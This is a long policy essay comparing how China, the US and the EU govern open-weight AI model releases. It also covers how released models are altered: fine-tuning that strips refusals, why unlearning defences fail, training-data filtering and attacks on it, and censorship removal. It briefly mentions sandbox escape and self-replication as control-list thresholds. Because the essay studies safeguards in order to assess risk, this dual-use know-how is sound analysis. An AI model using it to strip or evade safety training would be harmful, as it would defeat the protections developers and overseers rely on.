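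The ministry offers automatic authorization only for restricted technology, so it would not help with models on the prohibited list. That list includes AI that is highly capable of attacking computer systems. According to Colville's summary, the thresholds include success at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping from sandboxes (the sealed environments in which developers test software) and self-replication. The last two would also matter to anyone worried about a misaligned AI. A developer could not lawfully publish such a model for the first time, but the exemption would apply if someone had already published it. There is some logic to this, because a ban on exporting something that everyone has would achieve little.

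### What Chinese developers did in the meantime

The registration duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control, and in any other circumstances the ministry specifies. The list does not name open release, but an open licence lets people abroad use Chinese technology, which seems to fit the second case. ChinaTalk also notes that exporters must describe on the form any export made without a contract, and suggests that this may refer to open-sourcing.

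At least two companies seem to have read it that way. On 22 October, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. That was six days after the announcement, so registration can be quick. But the government had good reason to publicise cases that went smoothly, and a company still waiting would have had little reason to complain in public.

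One of these releases may have been DeepInfer, a system for running models more efficiently, which DeepSeek published four days after the announcement. Colville thinks the draft could cover it, because the entry for large models also includes methods for speeding up their operation, and DeepInfer does this for V4.1-Flash. ChinaTalk expects the draft to encourage early releases, since anything a company publishes before the final rules will count as public technology afterwards.

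Some companies have become more cautious. When Alibaba offered a flagship Qwen model only as a hosted service in spring 2026, some observers wondered whether the government was behind the decision. Webster concluded that it was probably commercial, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all published strong models soon afterwards. The decision also came before the reports of the ministry's meetings.

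Chinese developers have also reduced the offensive cyber ability of some new models, though fine-tuning might undo the reduction. This would be a sensible response to the draft, since a model good enough at attacks would be on the prohibited list. But developers might do the same because they fear American sanctions or don't want their name attached to a major attack. Webster had suggested watching open-weight models for signs of limits required by the government, but reduced ability alone doesn't show that the government required it.

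### Safety, competition or diplomacy

The ministry presents the AI controls as a safety measure. In its statement, it warns that non-state groups could use AI-written malicious code against infrastructure, defence and government systems, and says that AI must remain under human control. The prohibited entry on cyberattacks fits this explanation well, as does the decision not to restrict hosted services, since their developers can still monitor use.

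The entry for large models fits the aim of stopping dangerous releases less well, because ranking in the global top ten for training efficiency doesn't determine whether a model is dangerous. The test makes more sense if the aim is to keep the best models from foreign competitors. ChinaTalk classes this entry among those that mainly protect intellectual property. The same announcement covers solar panel technology, in which Chinese companies lead the world, and in the July meetings the ministry was worried about foreign takeovers. Meta had agreed to buy Manus, a start-up with Chinese origins that builds AI agents, before Chinese regulators had the deal reversed. Under the registration rules, a company must report such a change of control in advance.

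The ministry probably has a diplomatic motive too. It promises extra help with exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, and describes its policy as support for poorer countries. If China can grant or withhold access to the best open-weight models, it has something to bargain with. The United States has used advanced chips in the same way. Global Times rejects this kind of interpretation and calls the revision routine.

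These motives are compatible, and different officials may hold different ones. But a government that mainly feared misuse probably would not give near-automatic permission for the one kind of export it can never take back. Selling the weights to a single foreign bank would need a full licence, while giving them to everyone would need only automatic authorization. This difference makes sense if the ministry wants to stop foreign companies from buying exclusive control of Chinese technology but still wants the world to use Chinese models. The cyber entry looks like a safety measure in a policy that is mostly about competition.

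### The United States

American law does not generally require developers to get permission before publishing weights. President Biden's 2023 executive order required them to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not to seek approval, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, which uses the same threshold, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they can still release their models without state approval.

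The 2023 order also asked for a study of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, published it in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. A restriction on American companies would have had more effect then than it would now.

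Export law is the nearest American equivalent to China's catalogue, but it treats publication differently. The Export Administration Regulations do not apply to most technology and software that someone has made available to the public without restricting its further distribution, and posting a file on a public website normally counts. A company may therefore need a licence to send a controlled file to one customer in Beijing but not to post it publicly. The Chinese draft has the same exemption for technology that is already public, but it treats the first publication as an export.

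The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, an export control specifically for weights, kept this exclusion for published weights. It required licences to export the weights of the most powerful hosted models, again with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, which is when ChinaTalk dates the rescission, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. China was consulting on its own licences for weights that autumn.

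Congress or the Commerce Department could narrow the export-control exclusion for published material, as the rules already do for some gun files. Since 2020, files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm have remained under export control even when someone posts them online. Weights resemble these files in some ways, since both are instructions meant more for machines than for people.

A similar rule for weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In the 1990s the government required a licence to publish encryption software on the internet, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued. In 1999 a panel of a federal appeals court agreed with him that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on publication. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before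 the rehearing. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, but nobody can read a model's two trillion weights, so a court might decide that publishing them is closer to shipping a machine than to expressing an idea. It might also decide that researchers communicate through weights, or that a good enough security reason justifies the restriction. American courts are especially hostile to requiring official permission to publish, so a Chinese-style licence would be among the hardest restrictions to defend. A rule that punished reckless releases afterwards would be easier to defend, but it could not undo a release.

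The government has acted much more forcefully on hosted models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two AI models, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen. By 6 July, the same source was reporting that the department had withdrawn an export-control order on Anthropic's core models, apparently the same measure. The ban lasted only a few weeks, but it went further than the Chinese draft in one respect, because the draft would let foreigners keep using Chinese models through hosted services.

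No leading American company has tried to publish the weights of the world's most capable model, so nobody has seen how the US government would respond. Webster thinks the controls on Anthropic suggest that the government might step in. The officials who restricted foreign access to a hosted model would presumably object even more to a company publishing the weights. It is uncertain whether they could stop the release in time and keep an order in force through a lawsuit.

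### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the release of models. It requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use, are exempt from the first two duties but must still meet the other two.

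Many open-weight models do not qualify. The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or limit the number of users. Mistral's licence for Medium 3.5 would probably not qualify because of its revenue limit.

The exemption also does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning that they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate others. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, but unless it succeeds, it must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply whether or not the weights are open, and they apply to foreign developers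 who offer a model in the EU.

The European threshold is a tenth of the Chinese one. The largest Chinese training runs, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, are above the European threshold and well below China's. On compute alone, a Chinese developer might have to prove to European regulators that its open-weight model is acceptably safe, even though it would not need a licence from the Chinese government.

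Even so, the Act does not make developers wait for approval. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, and may then publish. The notification could reach the Commission before release, since developers plan their training runs in advance. If the Commission has serious concerns, it can demand changes and, as a last resort, order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Such an order would work for a hosted model, but recalling an open-weight model after publication would remove only the official copy, so the Commission would have to act between the notification and the upload.

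The European Commission could also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A French company like Mistral has to take that seriously. A company in Beijing with no staff or property in Europe might not, although it would risk losing European customers. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only in August 2026, so there are few cases to judge them by.

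### Greater power, little used

China's government has more power to prevent a release than its American or European counterparts. It can restrict a technology before it has finished writing the rule, as the registration duty shows. It can summon the few companies that matter and tell them what it wants, with no independent court to overrule it and no free press to report a dispute. Companies may comply with just a hint. An American official can also call a company, but the company can refuse, sue and tell reporters.

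Even in China, the government's power to stop a release has limits. Moonshot's employees could upload a model's weights in minutes, and the government could ruin the company afterwards but could not retrieve the weights. The threat of punishment is probably enough to deter a company with offices and investors in China. It would work less well on a company that had moved its researchers abroad, which may be one reason the ministry wants to know about changes of control.

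There is no public record of China blocking the release of an open-weight model. The ministry has held meetings, proposed a list and made companies register, and the two companies known to have registered then published their models. The ministry may have refused other releases in private, which would leave little trace. Colville expects it to monitor open releases more than obstruct them, but he notes that it can now delay or block them whenever it likes. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models because their government permits it, and that permission now depends on a procedure that officials can tighten without a new law.

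This supports only part of the claim that closed regimes can stop a release and open societies cannot. A closed regime can more easily stop its own developers, but doing so does not protect it more than other countries. The catalogue controls only what leaves China. If Moonshot shared new weights only with companies inside the country, the export rules would not apply, and a Chinese criminal might get them more easily than an American one. If Moonshot did not release the weights at all, both countries would be equally protected. When China holds back an open-weight model, it also protects people in open societies that could not have stopped the release themselves.

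## What it takes to alter and run a released model

The exposure argument assumes that anyone who obtains a model's weights can remove the safeguards and run the result. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write that altering a released model "requires little expertise or cost". They point to the thousands of "uncensored" versions of open-weight models on Hugging Face, where hundreds of altered copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared after its release.

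These copies prove only that some people can alter a model, but that may be enough, because once one skilled person posts an altered copy, users who just want a model that doesn't refuse can download it. The claim that anyone can alter and run a model is harder to defend when the user wants to teach it dangerous material that its developer left out, or to run one of the largest models.

### Why refusals are easy to undo

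A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first stage in which it learns to predict text. The developer then trains it on a much smaller set of examples, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. This second stage teaches the model to refuse such requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a little more training can undo the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that retraining gpt-oss to comply reduced its refusals to almost zero and preserved its general abilities. People also retrain models for better reasons, such as removing Chinese political censorship.

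Researchers have tried to make finished models forget dangerous knowledge, a process called unlearning. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found that these defences perform much worse in other researchers' tests than their inventors claim. The inventors often report that a defence survives fine-tuning on thousands of examples. When other people attack it, even the best defence lasts only several hundred steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after a small batch of text. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge.

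### Filtering the training data

If knowledge is hard to remove from a model, a developer can try to keep the model from acquiring it. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the strictest filter, they listed terms from 24,453 documents on biology with possible weapons uses, and discarded any training document that contained at least two of those terms. This removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the last phase of training, a milder version used a second program to keep harmless documents that the list would have removed. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

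O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, and no better than chance when the test didn't show them the possible answers. Their general knowledge did not suffer. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text soon undid those added defences, but it did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. A company that adapts a model with added defences to its own documents could therefore weaken the safeguards by accident.

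A filtered model can still use information that a user gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. One of the added defences blocked this, but none of the defences held against fine-tuning combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right passage may not gain much from the model.

The computing for 10,000 steps is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100, given a suitable dataset. Getting that dataset may be the main obstacle. The harmless biology dataset and its tests, together with similar material for other fields, cost over $200,000 to create, and a dangerous dataset would probably require rarer expertise.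 Nobody knows how good the data would have to be.

### Later tests of filtering

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. Their models, which had up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers filtered out medical knowledge as a stand-in. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about one 30th. Undoing the word-and-phrase filtering took about ten times as much fine-tuning as undoing a leading unlearning method.

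Developers might do better still by training against the unwanted subject throughout pretraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined this with filtering, again with medicine. At about a billion parameters, the model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest, which is encouraging for larger models. But 2.09 million tokens is only about fifteen novels' worth of text, so undoing the defence still takes little data.

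Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences, with sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. This hurt performance on viral proteins, especially in the larger models, but hardly changed performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed data restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing.

The most direct challenge to *Deep Ignorance* is *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026). They attacked the same models again and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear, or even reverse, after changes that took little compute and left each model's initial answers the same. They also proved that a model that lacks dangerous information at release won't necessarily be slow to learn it. These results make the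 tenfold advantage look much less secure, but the attacks lasted only 293 steps, with three runs of each, so they don't settle how the models compare over 10,000 steps.

Filtering training data is useful against people who download a model and only ask it questions, because there is less for them to find. It is a weak defence against someone who has the missing data and can fine-tune the model on it.

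### Missing facts and general skills

A particular fact about a virus may appear in only a few thousand documents, and a model trained without them has little basis for inferring it. The ability to program comes from millions of documents, nearly all of them harmless, and a model that can find software flaws to repair can also find flaws to exploit. If a developer removed every hacking guide from the training data, the model would lose some specialised facts but keep most of the skill. A filter strict enough to remove the skill would leave a model that can't program.

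O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction between knowledge and tendencies, such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data, which sometimes made models easier to attack. They suspected that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to resist it. O'Brien and colleagues think this may hold for tendencies but not for precise scientific knowledge, though they call this speculation. Rathi and Radford's results are consistent with this, since their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

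Casper and colleagues likewise conclude that filtering works best on whole scientific or engineering fields. They leave open whether it can limit hacking, because attack and defence overlap so much. By the same reasoning, it should do little against fraud or disinformation, which mostly require fluent writing.

Even in biology, partial filtering of the training data may not reduce a model's ability. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same cut. They found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as they would have expected if its data had not been cut.

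### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker with specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it much further. They then trained the model as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's own methods. For biology, they trained it on specialist material and taught it to use a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 practice hacking challenges.

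The altered model scored one point higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models, on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. The two were about level on further tests run by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation. The altered model was slightly better than the leading open-weight models on some tests, but worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking training hardly helped. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures occurred because the models managed their time badly, struggled with their tools and abandoned promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

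OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The study probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead over its open-weight rivals, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same extra training. But they may have missed better ways to bring out dangerous abilities, since their datasets were small and they didn't put back the material OpenAI had filtered out. Özcan and colleagues object that the process had no external oversight. Outside groups ran some tests and commented on the work, but OpenAI set the thresholds and made the decision.

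The results are now a poor guide to the leading open-weight models. The study used versions of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 for comparison, and all three have stronger successors. The hacking results are probably the most outdated, because the models failed for lack of general skill, which improves with each generation. Some Chinese developers now reduce the offensive cyber ability of their models, which suggests they think the models would otherwise have enough of it to matter. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach "High" if progress continued.

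DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss, without comparable tests. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported attacking it by fine-tuning before release. If so, the public has no worst-case estimate for Kimi K3 or the other Chinese models that now lead the field.

### How much hardware a model needs

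For a model to run at a useful speed, its weights should fit in the memory of the chips that process them. In a common compressed format, each parameter takes up 4 bits, or half a byte, so Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters need 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill ten. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running a model takes about 20% more memory than its weights, which raises the number to twelve. At the early-2025 price of $32,000 each, twelve H200s cost $384,000 before servers and electricity.

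Altering a model usually takes more memory than running it. Solaiman and colleagues give a figure of 3.25 terabytes for fine-tuning the whole of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, or about eight bytes per parameter. The same ratio gives a rough estimate for other models:

| | 30 billion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights at 4 bits** | 15 GB | 1.4 TB |
| **Memory to run** | 18 GB | 1.7 TB |
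| **Hardware to run** | One 24 GB consumer card | 12 H200s |
| **Memory to fine-tune fully** | 240 GB | 22 TB |
| **Hardware to fine-tune fully** | 2 H200s | About 160 H200s |

At the same price, 160 accelerators would cost about $5 million. Many users could manage with far fewer by using kinds of fine-tuning that adjust only a small part of the model, though the results may be worse.

### Renting, and smaller models

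Few people need to buy this hardware, because they can rent it. Maiwald and colleagues assume an H200 rents for $5 an hour, so a private copy of Kimi K3 would cost about $60 an hour to run, which a hobbyist could afford for an evening. Running it continuously would cost about $43,000 a month, and after nine months buying the accelerators would have been cheaper. Even renting the 160 accelerators for a day would cost only about $19,000, if a cloud company had that many available.

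It is cheaper still to use a company that already runs the model and charges by the amount of text. In early 2025, a million tokens of output from DeepSeek V3 cost $1.10. But these customers, much like users of a hosted model, can't alter the weights unless the company lets them.

Developers also train small models to imitate the answers of large ones, a method called distillation. The small model gains some of the large model's ability. DeepSeek used R1 to train several small models this way and published them, including one with 8 billion parameters that runs on a personal computer. These models are weaker than R1, but users don't need a cloud company to run them and so leave no record with one.

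### Access to computing under different governments

In the United States, almost anyone can buy a gaming graphics card or rent accelerators from a cloud company. American law does not generally require these companies to verify the identities of domestic customers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring them to verify foreign customers, but the rule would not have covered an American planning fraud.

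China's cybersecurity law requires many online services to register users under their real names, and the big Chinese cloud companies comply. A fraudster who rents AI chips from Alibaba therefore gives a name to a company that must help the police. He might use a stolen identity or rent abroad, and a name doesn't reveal what he runs, but he still risks being identified, which a fraudster in the United States can more easily avoid.

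Open societies could have this advantage too. They already make banks verify their customers, and they could make cloud companies do the same for anyone who rents a dozen accelerators. This would not require the police to read private messages or search homes. The rule would not affect people who run small models on their own machines, but China's rule doesn't affect them either.

American export controls make powerful chips scarcer in China, though not equally for everyone. A state agency or large company needs only a dozen or so accelerators to run Kimi K3, far fewer than the 8,192 Huawei chips China Telecom used for training. Such a buyer could use Huawei's chips or older Nvidia stock. In December 2025, President Trump also said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Accelerators are probably harder to get for smaller buyers and for the companies that would rent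 to them.

Export controls do little to stop people in China from running smaller models. In 2023, the United States restricted exports of the RTX 4090, then Nvidia's fastest gaming card, and Nvidia made a slower version for China with the same 24 gigabytes of memory. A hobbyist in Shanghai can run a 30-billion-parameter model on that version. If scarce chips do protect China from the misuse of larger models, that protection comes from the American government's restrictions rather than the Chinese government's control over its citizens.

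### Four kinds of user

The table ranks four typical users by resources, from most to least:

| User | What it can run | What it can alter |
|---|---|---|
| **State agency** | The largest models, privately and continuously | Any model, with specialist data of its own |
| **Firm** | The largest models, if it can justify the cost | Most models, using its own staff and business data |
| **Criminal group** | Small models privately, and the largest on rented machines | Small models, and larger ones if it can hire the skill |
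| **Hobbyist** | Small models at home, and the largest for a few hours | Small models, in simple ways |

All four can download a copy that somebody else has already altered. The order usually holds, but a large technology company has more computing power than most governments, and a rich criminal group could outspend a small firm. The need to hide holds criminal groups back, because it makes it harder to rent a lot of hardware for months or to recruit experts.

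How much these limits matter depends on the crime. It is fair to say that "anyone" could use a model to write fraudulent messages, because a small model that doesn't refuse is probably enough, and all four users could get one under either kind of government. The same isn't true of getting help with a biological weapon. A terrorist group may need a much stronger model for that and, if the developer has filtered the training data well, also rare data and the skill to use it.

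## Whether a state can control weights already in circulation

Once a model's weights are in circulation, the developer can no longer control them, so any control has to come from the state. A fraudster in Shanghai and one in Chicago can both get an altered small model if neither government can stop the file from reaching them.

Deleting the original DeepSeek R1 page from Hugging Face would leave the versions derived from it online. The site lists 285 fine-tuned versions of R1, including R1 1776, from the American search company Perplexity. Perplexity's model page, *R1 1776*, lists 25 further versions that other people made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging that model, and shows 57,030 downloads in a single month.

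A government's reach depends on where the weights are:

| Where the weights are | What a state can do | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Download site** | Order a domestic site to delete them, or block a foreign one | Mirrors, and copies people already have |
| **Service that runs the model for the public** | License it, inspect it or close it | Services abroad |
| **Derived model** | Treat it like the original, if officials can recognise it | Models whose makers hide or don't know their origin |
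| **Private machine** | Search it, or punish the owner after a crime | Nearly everything, unless someone informs |

### China's registration of public AI services

China regulates AI mainly at the second of these places. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must pass a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A company whose app only calls a model that someone else has filed goes through a simpler local registration. By 1 November 2025, companies had completed 611 filings and 306 registrations, including 73 filings and 35 registrations in the previous two months, according to *China TMT*, a newsletter from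 the law firm Bird & Bird.

The assessment covers which topics a model will discuss. Under technical guidance from 2024, companies had to test their models on at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of them. It also had to answer at least 95% of a second set, which included acceptable questions about Chinese politics and history. Under the same guidance, companies that used someone else's model had to choose one that had been through filing, which in effect kept foreign weights out of public chatbots.

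The regulator can enforce these rules because a public service has an owner and an address. In November 2025 it announced action against apps that had failed to label AI-generated content, and Bird & Bird report that it removed some from app stores.

The Interim Measures exclude companies, universities and other organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a bank in Shenzhen can run an unfiled model for its own staff. A student who runs one on a laptop isn't providing a service to anyone, so she doesn't have to file it either. Other laws still govern what she does with the output. The police can punish her for posting a forbidden political text whether she or the model wrote it, and since September 2025 she has had to label AI-generated content that she posts.

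Regulators have begun to pay attention to private hardware. In November 2025 a Chinese standards committee consulted on security guidelines for "all-in-one machines", computers sold with a large model already installed. The draft covers the companies that make and install these machines and the people who use them, but not someone who downloads a model onto an ordinary gaming computer.

### Blocked sites and domestic copies

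Since 2023, people in mainland China have generally needed a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic around the national firewall, to open Hugging Face. The government has never published an order explaining why. Chinese developers still upload their models to the site for foreign users, while people in China can download the same models from ModelScope, which Alibaba runs. Unofficial mirrors also copy much of Hugging Face's catalogue to addresses that work there.

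China's block on Hugging Face does little to keep capable weights out of the country, since Chinese companies distribute their own at home. It has more effect on which versions are easy to find, because Alibaba has strong reason to delete uploads that offend the authorities, while Hugging Face can ignore the authorities' objections.

Using an unauthorised VPN can bring a fine of up to 15,000 yuan, about $2,000, though many people use one without being punished. One person with a VPN is enough to bring a model into the country, and a compressed model with 8 billion parameters fits on a cheap memory stick.

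### Political censorship in the weights

The Chinese government has its own reason to worry about altered models. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or slant certain political subjects, and people who have the weights can retrain the models to stop doing this. This threatens the government's control over information more than it threatens the population.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) measured this censorship in R1. They collected questions on subjects that Chinese censors had removed from the internet, and dropped any that models from OpenAI or Meta flagged as unsafe. This left 10,030 English questions that R1 censored. R1 refused only 2.7% of them outright and answered the rest with stock praise of China or the official position.

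The researchers selected these questions because they were censored, so the questions can't be used to measure how often R1 censors sensitive questions in general. To measure this, Naseh and colleagues wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects. When they translated the original 10,030 questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

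Language made a large difference in a later model too. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. In Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in the test, about as many as the most censored Chinese model CAISI had examined. The figure was 7% in English and lower in Spanish and Arabic. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which argues for tighter American policy, claims that CAISI has found this alignment increasing with every new Chinese model, in English as well as Mandarin. The results for Kimi K2 Thinking do not fit that claim well, because CAISI itself described the model as relatively uncensored outside Chinese.

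Counting refusals can also understate censorship. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compared nine open-weight models and found that slanted answers were much more common than refusals. Qwen3.5-9B did not flatly refuse any of 16 politically sensitive questions about China, yet its answers got the highest possible score for slant. Sixteen questions is a small test, but *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, also found few refusals and a good deal of censorship in the wording. The regulator's limit on refusing acceptable questions may have encouraged this, since a company can satisfy both halves of the 2024 guidance if its model answers questions about Chinese history with the official version.

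Some of the censorship comes from the website that hosts a model, not from the weights, so a user who downloads the weights avoids it. Naseh and colleagues ran QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, on their own hardware and asked it their 10,030 questions, and it clearly refused only 13. The same model was far stricter on Alibaba's website.

### Training the censorship out

Perplexity made R1 1776 by training R1 further on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored subjects. Perplexity reports that it then tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages and found that mathematics and reasoning had not declined. Naseh and colleagues gave R1 1776 the 10,030 questions that R1 had censored and found no censored answers.

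The answers were not always right, though. Naseh and colleagues took 600 of the questions and compared R1 1776's answers with those they got from the original R1 after bypassing its censorship. They used two OpenAI models to pick the more accurate answer in each pair. One picked the original R1's answer in 62.5% of cases and the other in 58.2%. In one example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The AI judges may have made mistakes, but the result suggests that Perplexity trained the model to answer freely on subjects about which it had learned little.

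Removing political censorship doesn't have to remove the other safeguards. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reduced political refusals in a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters while keeping 99% of its safety performance on a standard test of harmful requests. The method does not change what the model learned, however, so the model may still give slanted answers to questions it once refused.

Censorship can also disappear when a developer trains a new model on the answers of a censored one. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an experiment by CTGT, an American company that used DeepSeek V4 Flash to train a smaller model for financial work. CTGT compared the two on 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention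 camps, while the new model's answer described the evidence for them. CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over.

The training data may be the reason, since answers about mathematics or bond prices contain little censorship for a model to copy. Naseh and colleagues found that the six small models DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers censored at most 0.3% of the 10,030 questions. But when they added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 examples, the resulting model censored 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan. A developer who wanted the censorship to spread could therefore add it with few examples.

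### Do people use local models to escape censorship?

When Naseh and colleagues tested DeepSeek's small models in English, the models answered almost everything that R1 would not. Some of these models run on a laptop, and people in China can get them without a VPN, so they may offer an easy way around the censors. However, the test counted only refusals and stock answers, so it may have missed slanted ones, and the models may be more restricted in Chinese. Small models also contain less factual knowledge, which is a serious weakness for someone who wants to learn what happened in 1989.

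R1 1776 is a better source but much harder to run, since even in compressed form it needs at least three H200 GPUs. A company or university in China could run it privately, but few dissidents could.

No one knows how many people in China or other closed regimes use local models this way. A model running offline leaves no public record, and Perplexity's download figures do not show where the users live. The censorship studies tested models and did not survey users. Gladstein's dissident shows what a local model makes possible but not how common such use is. Interviews with recent exiles or anonymous surveys of VPN users would be better evidence. For most people, a VPN that opens foreign news sites is probably more useful than a small model with gaps in its information.

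### Limits on Chinese models in open societies

Governments in open societies started by restricting DeepSeek on their own devices. In early 2025 Texas banned it from state devices, and Australia ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from theirs. These bans are fairly easy to enforce, since an employer can decide what its staff install. Both governments acted largely out of fear that DeepSeek's hosted service would send data to China, a problem that doesn't arise when an agency runs the weights on its own disconnected servers.

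The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 started a debate in the United States about much wider limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5 and of obtaining restricted chips. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, raised the possibility of sanctions. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations. After American security agencies repeated them in September, the ministry threatened countermeasures in a statement translated by Sinocism (2026).

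Almost 200 companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator and the email company Proton, wrote to President Trump through a new group, the Little Tech Association, urging him not to ban Chinese open-weight models. They argued that a ban on American downloads would not stop the models from spreading elsewhere, and asked for targeted safeguards instead, according to The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration not to ban Chinese open-source*. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports their warning that a ban would put hundreds of start-ups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic. A White House official dismissed reports of planned restrictions as speculation.

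The signatories predict "hundreds" of failures, but they would bear the losses and have an obvious interest in cheap models. Some start-ups that lost access to Kimi K3 could switch to gpt-oss or pay for a hosted model. Their argument about the spread of the models is stronger, because an American ban would not remove copies from servers in Singapore or São Paulo. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reports that these companies and others signed a separate letter, which argued that premature limits on open-weight models would drive users to Chinese AI. China's Commerce Ministry cited the start-ups' letter as evidence that American industry opposes sanctions, in a statement that appears in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

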